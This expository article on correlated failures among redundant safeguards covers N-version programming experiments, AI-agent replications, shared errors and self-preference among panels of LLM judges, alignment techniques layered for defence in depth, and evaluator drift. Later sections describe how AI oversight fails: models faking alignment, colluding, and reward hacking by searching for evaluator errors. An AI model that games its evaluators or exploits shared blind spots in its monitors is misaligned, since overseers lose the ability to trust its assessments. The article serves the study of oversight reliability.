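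Five evaluators from five laboratories, with different training and employers, can still fail together. If a drug causes harm only after ten years, all five may miss it because a two-year trial would not show it. A low error rate does not protect against shared failures either, because they depend on how unevenly the errors fall across cases. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a low rate of coincident errors does not in itself imply independence.

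They analysed an invented population of programs that fail on average on 2 inputs in 10,000, with one program in ten failing on the hardest inputs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would be enough to get the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen.

Adding versions can even increase the failure rate. Suppose 60 percent of possible programs fail on a particular 1 percent of inputs and none fail elsewhere. On average, one program fails on 0.6 percent of inputs, a majority vote of three fails on 0.65 percent, and a majority vote of a very large panel fails on the full 1 percent. Condorcet's competence condition therefore has to hold for each input, or at least for most of the difficult ones. Eckhardt and Lee prove that majority voting does at least as well as one program, on average, if no input causes more than half of the possible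 programs to fail.

These results are averages over random choices of programs. A particular pair might never fail together, but nobody can identify it in advance without further information.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee draw all their programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use deliberately different methods, so that an input may be difficult for one method and easy for another. If the difficulties under methods A and B are θ_A and θ_B, then

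P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that one method fails on tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose again that programs fail half the time on 1 percent of inputs, but that methods A and B have trouble with entirely different inputs. A program written by method A and one written by method B will then never fail on the same input, whereas programs that failed independently sometimes would. If instead the methods share a tenth of their difficult inputs, the two programs fail together on 0.025 percent of all inputs. That is ten times as often as independence predicts, and a tenth as often as two programs written by the same method.

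According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the covariance is probably not negative in practice, but Eckhardt and Lee's result is then the worst case. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. So if two methods are equally reliable and their difficulties vary equally, mixing them is never worse than using one of them twice. (Pairing a good method with a much weaker one can be worse.)

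Individual faults are sometimes negatively correlated. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes programs that teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote for a nuclear reactor's protection system. Researchers later switched individual faults on and off to see which ones caused failures together. Some pairs never did, because one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0. Similarly, if one evaluator erred only by approving products and another only by refusing them, they could never both be wrong about the same product. Each mistake would show up as a disagreement for somebody else to investigate.

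Identical programs can fail separately if they run under slightly different conditions. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software. The pair survived 82 percent of the failures that software caused, because many faults appear only when a machine is in a particular state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state.

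### The experiment of 1986

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the first experiment designed to test whether people who work apart make the same mistakes (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

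Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another. They accepted a program once it had passed 200 random tests, and they used different tests for each program to avoid filtering out the same faults from all of them. Then they ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. They checked the results against a reference program that had been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy in a program's 241 outputs as a failure.

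The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average one failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255. This is 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of the same inputs, though less than one shared failure would be expected if the two were independent.

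Some students made the same mistake. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one checked whether the angle between the points was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because a computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

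Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. When asked which parts had caused them the most trouble, the students gave very similar answers. Another possibility is that testing catches unusual mistakes more easily and leaves the common ones behind. Bishop reviews an earlier experiment with a similar pattern. Of the 104 faults found in three reactor programs, 12 came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of them came from the specification. Training may similarly remove the errors peculiar to one evaluator and leave those that everyone makes. Evaluators' error rates would fall, but their remaining errors would be more alike.

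### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly objected that students working without a prescribed method, and facing only 200 acceptance tests, would produce faults that a rigorous process would have removed. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The 200 tests only decided whether a program could enter the experiment, since the students had already tested their own work. The UCLA experiments had also used students. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by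 a student with no professional experience.

The critics also said their own results were different. In a UCLA study of six flight-control programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that this counts faults, while a voting system depends on whether failures coincide. In their own study, many of the faults that caused coincident failures had looked unrelated. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence, whereas a NASA study of twenty programs had tested the assumption of independence and rejected it. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the NASA team.

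Avizienis and a colleague also thought that the six-page specification described too small a task to give the programmers much room to differ, and compared it with the 64-page specification in the UCLA study. Knight and Leveson answered that theirs was short because it left the choice of algorithms to the programmers, while the longer one prescribed many of them.

Critics also objected to counting it as a system failure when two programs gave different wrong answers, because neither answer could win a majority. Knight and Leveson said that a system has failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. Who is right depends on what happens when the programs disagree. On part of the Swedish railways, two programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed, so two different errors were much safer than two identical ones. But this does not help an approval body whose evaluators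 say only yes or no, because any two who are wrong about a harmful product will both say yes.

Bishop, who reviewed nine such experiments, accepts that nobody can assume independence but gives a reason why the 1986 result may be extreme. The launch program combines many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition affects the output only when all the others are false. Two programs with unrelated errors will therefore tend to fail on the same inputs. Bishop reports that this effect could make coincident failures ten or a hundred times as common as independence predicts, and says the launch program may be "something of a 'worst case'". Safety reviews can hide errors in a similar way, because nobody notices that the evaluators have all misread one test if the product would fail another anyway.

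This effect cannot be the whole explanation, because the NASA programs had little scope for it and a majority vote among three of them still failed, on average, only four times less often than a single program. But the critics were partly right about process. In a later experiment with tighter control of the specification and much more testing, a majority vote among three programs failed about 13 times less often than a single program, and fewer of the faults were shared. The evidence therefore favours Knight and Leveson on independence, but a careful organisation can reduce the amount of dependence.

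### The same experiment with AI agents

Hiring 27 programmers to do the same job is expensive, which kept N-version programming confined to a few industries. AI has removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models, running in five agent systems, and asked each to write the program three times, in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

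More than half of the 48 programs did not fail on any of the million inputs. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Using agents from different companies did not reliably make the programs fail on different inputs. Ron and colleagues looked at the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs had failed at least once. In 87 of these pairs, the two programs had failed on exactly the same inputs.

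Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Most of the failing programs took the same shortcut to test this: they calculated the circle that passes through all three points. But a smaller circle will cover a long, flat triangle, so the programs wrongly reported that the points did not fit. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages.

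Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and a majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, because voting cannot remove an error that two of the three members share. None of the programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so a developer who had known to choose Codex would have gained nothing from voting.

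One specification is a narrow basis for conclusions about AI-written code in general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five programming languages. Average reliability rose from 0.88 with one program to 0.90 with a majority vote of three and 0.91 with a majority vote of five. These gains were 43 and 44 percent of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was 27 percent. Mixing programming languages helped slightly, and varying the instructions made very little difference.

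The programs failed together even more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest that a problem allows. When the researchers read the faulty code, they often found that one misunderstanding had caused what looked like many separate failures. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw.

No combination of models did better than the best model alone. The strongest pair reached a reliability of 0.97, while one of its members scored 0.98 alone. Most of the models were small or had been overtaken by 2026, and the stronger ones failed in less similar ways than the weaker ones, so combinations of newer models may do better. Still, anyone planning a panel of AI programs, or of AI judges, should first check whether its best member would do better without the others.

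### How much of the gain survives

The two launch experiments are close enough in design to compare. The last column follows from the failure rates of the individual programs.

| Failures per million inputs | One program | Majority of three | Majority of three if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, students | 702 | about 40 | about 1 |
| Ron and colleagues, AI agents | 387 | 131 | about 0.3 |

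With voting, the students' programs still failed nearly 40 times as often as independence would predict, and the agents' programs more than 400 times as often. But voting also cut failures by 94 percent compared with an average student's program, and by 66 percent compared with an average agent's. Losing independence therefore reduces the benefit of redundancy but does not eliminate it. Whether the remaining benefit is enough depends on the purpose. An agency that wants to make fewer ordinary mistakes might pay for a two-thirds reduction, but an aircraft manufacturer that has to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flying hours cannot rely on multiplying error rates to meet that limit.

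Testing can disprove independence between moderately reliable safeguards, but it cannot confirm it between extremely reliable ones. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two of them would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million, a hundred years of testing would probably still not produce a joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent when the real risk was a thousand times higher. Similarly, a regulator's clean record is weak evidence about whether all of its evaluators would miss the same rare disaster.

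Aircraft makers have drawn different conclusions from this. Airbus put separately developed software on the A320, A330 and A340, although the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against doing so for the 777 because, according to Littlewood and colleagues, it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, and this communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. Keeping overseers apart makes them less likely to adopt one another's mistakes, but it also stops them from correcting one another.

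Separate teams also give little protection against a wrong specification. Bishop warns that relying too heavily on software diversity may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification", and suggests using safeguards that do different jobs. For example, a reactor can have both shutdown rods and borated water, which stop the reaction in different ways. For an approval body, this would mean combining different kinds of evidence, such as laboratory trials before approval and injury reports afterwards, instead of asking five evaluators to read the same file.

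## Shared errors in panels of AI evaluators

Most panels of AI judges consist of several models reading the same file. The models make many of the same mistakes as one another, even though they usually come from different companies and do not confer. Knight and Leveson's programmers also shared mistakes despite working separately.

### Why models grade other models

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten AI models on diagnosing hospital patients. The researchers could not get experts to score every answer, so three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored them all without knowing which model had written which answer. Their scores agreed fairly well with 300 expert scores, although the AI judges were consistently stricter. Developers also use AI judges to rank chatbots and choose training data.

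A single AI judge may favour longer answers, whichever answer comes first, or answers it wrote itself. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter et al., 2024) proposed using a panel of smaller models from different families instead of one large judge. On six datasets, the panel did better than a single large judge and showed less bias towards its own members' answers, at less than a seventh of the cost. Condorcet's theorem suggests that adding judges would improve results further, but only if their errors are independent.

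### The effective number of overseers

The value of a panel depends on the correlation between its judges' errors. The correlation is 0 when one judge's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 when the judges always err together.

Suppose k judges have errors with the same variance v, and the average correlation between two judges is r. The sum of their errors has k variance terms of v and k(k − 1) covariance terms of rv. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average error:

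(v/k)[1 + (k − 1)r].

The average of n independent judges has a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of overseers:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it to calculate how much information a survey loses by questioning people in clusters. With no correlation, n equals k. As k grows, n approaches 1/r. If the correlation is 0.25, five judges are worth 2.5 independent ones, ten are worth 3.1, and no panel is worth more than four. The beta-factor model has a similar limit.

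### Nine judges worth two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

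The nine judges were wrong 28 to 36 percent of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. Together they were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Panels of five drawn from the nine were equivalent to 1.96 on average, and at a correlation of 0.391 no panel of any size could exceed about 2.6.

A majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns, and their majority was right about 94 percent of the time. The other three tasks showed a similar shortfall, and on all of them the best single judge beat the panel.

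| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

Unanimity was also a much weaker sign of correctness than it would have been with independent judges. In the main test, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers (9.1 percent) were wrong. With independent judges, the error rate would have been about 0.02 percent. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was right only 63.1 percent of the time when at least one judge dissented. But an approval body that treated nine matching verdicts as near-certain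 would be wrong about one time in eleven on similar questions.

To test whether questions that were hard for everybody caused the shortfall, Kohli grouped the questions by how much the 100 people had disagreed about them. Across the three language tasks, difficulty measured this way left at least 66 percent of the shortfall unexplained, even with ten groups. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, AI models and people find different inputs difficult.

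On the 179 questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. This makes it less likely that the models merely shared a defensible minority view on questions where the most common human answer was wrong. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness to the models' answers hardly changed the result. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced their effective number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent.

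People made more varied mistakes than the models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 independent ones on the three language tasks, roughly twice as many as the nine models. The estimate draws answers at random from the pool of 100 people, so it cannot show how ten people with the same training would do. It also favours the humans, because their own majority defines the correct answer, so an error that most of them share is not counted.

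More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy in the main test from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. The Dawid-Skene method, which infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, lowered it to 70.7 percent. Such a method can overestimate the reliability of judges who make the same mistakes, because they agree with one another. Across the four tasks, the best stable method closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Weighting the judges by their correlations closed 21 percent of the gap on one task but did worse than a simple majority on another.

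Better formulas for combining scores are more useful against a single faulty judge than against errors the judges share. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that one corrupted judge can bias an ordinary panel's score without limit, and proposes a more robust way to combine the scores.

### Thirty-two judges

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used a much larger panel on the same three language tasks. By Kohli's measure, its 32 judges were equivalent to only 1.97 to 2.23 independent ones.

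Other measures gave higher numbers. If 60 percent of people choose one answer and 40 percent another, a panel might be useful because its votes split in a similar way. The panel was worth 2.30 to 3.75 people when judged by how closely it matched such splits, and 4.24 to 6.50 when judged by how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were. The effective number therefore depends on what the panel is for, and an approval body that has to say yes or no should use the lowest figures.

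Li and colleagues also found that replacing some of the most accurate models with weaker ones can improve a panel. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. With the right replacements, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and the measure of variety by 25 to 56 percent, because the strong models they removed had duplicated one another. But the gains in accuracy were small, and finding the right replacements required human answers for comparison.

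### Better models make more similar mistakes

The panels above contain a few dozen models at most. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with the 13 percent expected by chance.

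Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on more wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed on more wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and design.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this. Goel and colleagues worry that as models' mistakes become harder for people to find, people will rely more on AI judges that have the same blind spots.

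They leave the cause open. Training may remove the unusual mistakes first, as acceptance testing did with Bishop's reactor programs. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, since two good models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly would appear to share an error. But Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that errors were more correlated on their cleanest dataset than on their noisiest, so mislabelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

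Shared errors can also weaken a system in which any one approval is enough. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market where each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model to read the applications, about 20 percent got none. Some of them were probably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were errors. Still, an applicant whom one model undervalues has a much lower chance of getting an interview elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

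### Judges that favour similar models

An AI judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it marks a wrong answer as right when it shares the mistake of the model it is grading. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong when it would have got the question wrong itself.

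Using a judge from another company removes only part of this favouritism. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without showing the judges the known solutions. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent, against 41 percent for the small Qwen model). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and whether the models were related.

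A Qwen judge may prefer answers from Qwen models because it is biased towards its own family, or because those answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) controlled for answer quality by checking whether the same answers did better with a judge from their own family than with other judges. It tested four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A cruder comparison had put the Qwen judge's bias at 16 percentage points and the Yi judge's at almost zero, but this method put both at 7.6. Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and by 6.7 on average.

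The preference remained when Awuni and colleagues accounted for blind human ratings of the answers. Familiarity may explain part of it. On average, judges found word fragments in answers from their own family about twice as probable as those in answers from another family. Including this in the analysis reduced the estimated preference by 61 percent, although that does not prove familiarity caused the preference. Replacing a panel balanced between the families with other panels also changed the result of 18.5 percent of the comparisons.

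### Judges of a different kind

If models built in similar ways make similar mistakes, adding a judge that works differently might reduce a panel's shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models that can reason before answering: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. All five models graded the same essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, which people had already rated.

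The two kinds of judge made largely the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the three language models' verdicts with Jev's 84 most confident mistakes on graded scales. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0 percent) repeated Jev's wrong answer, whereas independent errors would have given about 50 percent. For the Decider, the corresponding figures were 86.5 and 48 percent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8 percent of Jev's mistakes. A panel that pooled the judges' verdicts was never reliably better than its best member.

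Some of the shared errors may come from the instructions. The human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' written criteria left out, so every judge would have applied the same incomplete standard. The judges' training may also overlap. The Decider was trained partly on examples labelled by a model from the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna, and Jev's training data is undisclosed.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that AI models can share when they write and check software: training data, model ancestry, training methods, tools and instructions, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Switching to another company's model changes the training methods and perhaps the ancestry, but often leaves much of the training data the same. A mathematical proof or an exact test differs more, but only for the faults it covers. Ghanem therefore recommends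 measuring independence for each pair of models. A reviewer is not independent of a particular builder if it misses that builder's flaws more often than flaws planted from elsewhere.

### When a panel still helps

A panel can still be better than the single judge it replaces. In Kohli's main test, the average judge was right 67.5 percent of the time, so a majority vote gained 4.5 percentage points over a judge picked at random. To find the best judge, an organisation needs to test the candidates on questions with known answers, which it may not have. Kohli reconciles this with the 2024 results by saying Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge. They report in their own summary that the panel outperformed a single large judge, but the largest judge is not necessarily the best.

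Panels have beaten their best member in some tests. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law, cites earlier work in which three models graded law examinations. When the models had the full grading materials, pooling their marks raised agreement with experts by up to 0.15 over the best of the three, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging may help more with essay marks than with yes-or-no questions, because each grader's marks contain random variation that the average can cancel out.

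Other tests found almost no gain from using a panel. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61 percent of the time, against 89.55 percent for the best single judge. When the judges debated, they were 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the strongest participant alone. Adding copies of the same judge also helped little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one copy of a small model was right 46.3 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five copies was right 48.2 percent of the time.

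A second judge can also reveal doubtful cases by disagreeing with the first. When Gorbett and colleagues paired classifiers trained on the internal activity of different models, disagreement exposed about 40 percent of the more accurate classifier's errors. An organisation with some human reviewers could send them the disputed cases, although both judges would still miss the other 60 percent of those errors.

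Most of this evidence comes from questions with a few fixed answers, where errors are easy to count. The AI judges in Kohli's study date from 2024 and 2025, and several in the favouritism studies are older. Rao and Callison-Burch used 2026 models and still found heavily shared errors, so the problem persists in newer models. Whether panels do better on long, open-ended work is much less certain, and the German law result is a reason to test it.

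### More accurate or more different

An organisation adding a second overseer may have to choose between an accurate one and one that makes different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues separate the two effects. If two overseers each accept a false claim with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is r, the chance that both accept it is

p² + rp(1 − p).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. Suppose each overseer accepts 20 percent of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Then 9.8 percent of false claims are accepted by both overseers. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 would lower this to 8.2 percent. Halving each overseer's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower it to 4.2 percent.

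Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families. They recorded what each model said about a claim and trained classifiers, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but cut joint false approvals only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, joint false approvals rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, although the correlation fell. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers lowered joint false approvals from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. Almost all of the improvement came from greater accuracy, since the part due to shared errors fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 percentage points.

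These results are for two overseers, where chance overlap and shared errors matter about equally. In a larger panel that has to be unanimous, chance overlap soon becomes negligible but shared errors remain, so diversity matters more.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the correct answers. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, both must be wrong about one of these claims. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions like this revealed 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. The check cannot detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

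### Layers of alignment techniques

The same reasoning applies to the methods developers use to make an AI system safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines "defence in depth", which means using several methods so that one still works if another fails. With ten methods that each fail 10 percent of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10 percent if they always coincide.

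Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses another model's preferences, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a less capable supervisor.
- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
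- Representation engineering changes the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, and a new AI learns from the combined result.

They then ask whether each technique could fail under seven conditions. Developers may refuse to pay for it. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. A model may learn early in training to fake good behaviour. Several models may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave much more widely (emergent misalignment). Judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. A model may apply what it learned in training to new situations in dangerous ways.

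| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging is hard | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | Risk | Risk | – | Risk | Risk | Risk |
| AI feedback | – | Risk | Risk | Risk | Risk | Risk | Risk |
| Weak-to-strong | – | Risk | Risk | Risk | Risk | Risk | Risk |
| Debate | Unclear | Risk | – | Risk | Risk | Risk | Risk |
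| Representation engineering | – | – | Risk | – | – | – | Risk |
| Scientist AI | Risk | Unclear | – | Unclear | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | Risk | – | – | – | – | – | Risk |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest techniques to adopt, but they share five of the seven conditions. Using all three therefore gives much less protection than three independent techniques would. Dung and Mai favour combining debate with representation engineering, because debate is meant to expose deception and representation engineering is less vulnerable to most of debate's other weaknesses. According to the table, dangerous generalisation could still defeat both.

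Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are debatable. It marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, for example, while their text says that AIs working on separate subtasks might deceive and collude. The table also does not show how often two techniques that share a failure condition would fail together. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception but each miss different deceptive models. Some of the techniques may also be incompatible, since Scientist AI would need a different training process from the one developers now use.

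Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures differ from those of existing ones. A large enough difference can justify this. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. Adding one that fails 5 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between their failures, leaves a 3.8 percent chance that both fail. Adding an independent one that fails 20 percent of the time leaves only a 2 percent chance, even though it fails four times as often. But in Gorbett and colleagues' tests, switching to another family of models reduced the correlation by only about 0.1. That would rarely make up for a much less accurate overseer.

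## When the standard drifts or is gamed

Kohli and others measured how AI judges' errors correlate at one moment, on questions that weren't chosen to fool them. Over time, an evaluator's standard may drift, and the people or machines it oversees may discover where it is wrong. The correlation then affects both how much of the error a panel can average away and how much of it anyone will notice.

### A standard that wanders

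Suppose one of the approval body's evaluators scores products out of 100, and the evaluator's standard follows a random walk, shifting up or down each month with a standard deviation of 1 point. The shifts are independent, so their variances add, and after t months the total shift has a standard deviation of √t points. The evaluator's scores are typically off by 5 points after 25 months and by 10 points after 100 months.

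If five evaluators drift independently, the variance of their average score after 25 months is 25/5, or 5, so the average is typically 2.2 points off. If their drifts have a correlation of 0.4, the variance is 13 and the typical error is 3.6 points. At that correlation, adding more evaluators cannot bring the typical error below 3.2 points.

Averaging across evaluators slows drift but doesn't stop it. A single evaluator is typically 5 points off after 25 months, five correlated evaluators after 48 months, and five independent ones after 125 months.

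A random walk is an optimistic model of drift because it has no preferred direction. The normalisation of deviance at NASA moved steadily towards leniency. If all five evaluators become 0.2 points more lenient each month, their average score is 5 points too lenient after 25 months, the same error a single evaluator would make.

### What disagreement reveals

Independent drift also pulls the evaluators apart. Let disagreement mean the average squared distance between each evaluator's score and the panel's average. For J evaluators whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that its expected value is

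σ²(1 − 1/J)(1 − ρ).

For the five evaluators after 25 months, this gives:

| Drift of the five evaluators | Variance of the panel's average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 20 |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 13 | 12 |
| Identical | 25 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 25, the variance of one evaluator's drift. Disagreement between evaluators reveals only the part of the drift that averaging removes.

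An approval body can use this by occasionally having all five evaluators score the same product, as in Kahneman's noise audits. If they started in agreement and drifted independently, their scores after 25 months would typically be about 4.5 points from the panel's average. The body would then know that standards had moved, even without knowing the right score. A body with one evaluator gets no warning of this kind. A body whose five evaluators have all drifted together doesn't get one either, unless it also rescores old cases with known answers.

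However, disagreement between evaluators doesn't show which of them has drifted. If four evaluators attend the same course and become 5 points more lenient while the fifth stays the same, the fifth looks like the outlier. A body that retrains outliers would then retrain the only evaluator who was still right.

### Search finds the errors

Drift produces errors regardless of which products are submitted, but a developer who games a standard looks for errors to exploit. This can be very easy, because the developer can submit many versions and pick the one that scores highest, without knowing anything about the evaluator's weaknesses. Suppose a developer has 100 equally good versions of a pesticide, and the evaluator's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The evaluator will overrate the highest-scoring version by 12.5 points on average.

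AI developers routinely do this kind of search. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to improve another model. They may generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, or train the model to produce answers that score higher.

Afrin and Shihab recount that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and optimised answers against a smaller one. The large model's scores rose at first but fell with more optimisation, even though the optimisation was pushing up the small model's score, which was the developer's own measure. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that learn directly from preference data without a separate reward model.

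One remedy is to use several reward models. In *Reward model ensembles help mitigate overoptimization* (2024), Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine them: taking the average score, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. The last two rules, which are more cautious, could greatly reduce the damage from overoptimization, especially when the training data contained wrong labels. Taking the lowest score is similar to requiring unanimity, since an answer does well only if every reward model scores it highly.

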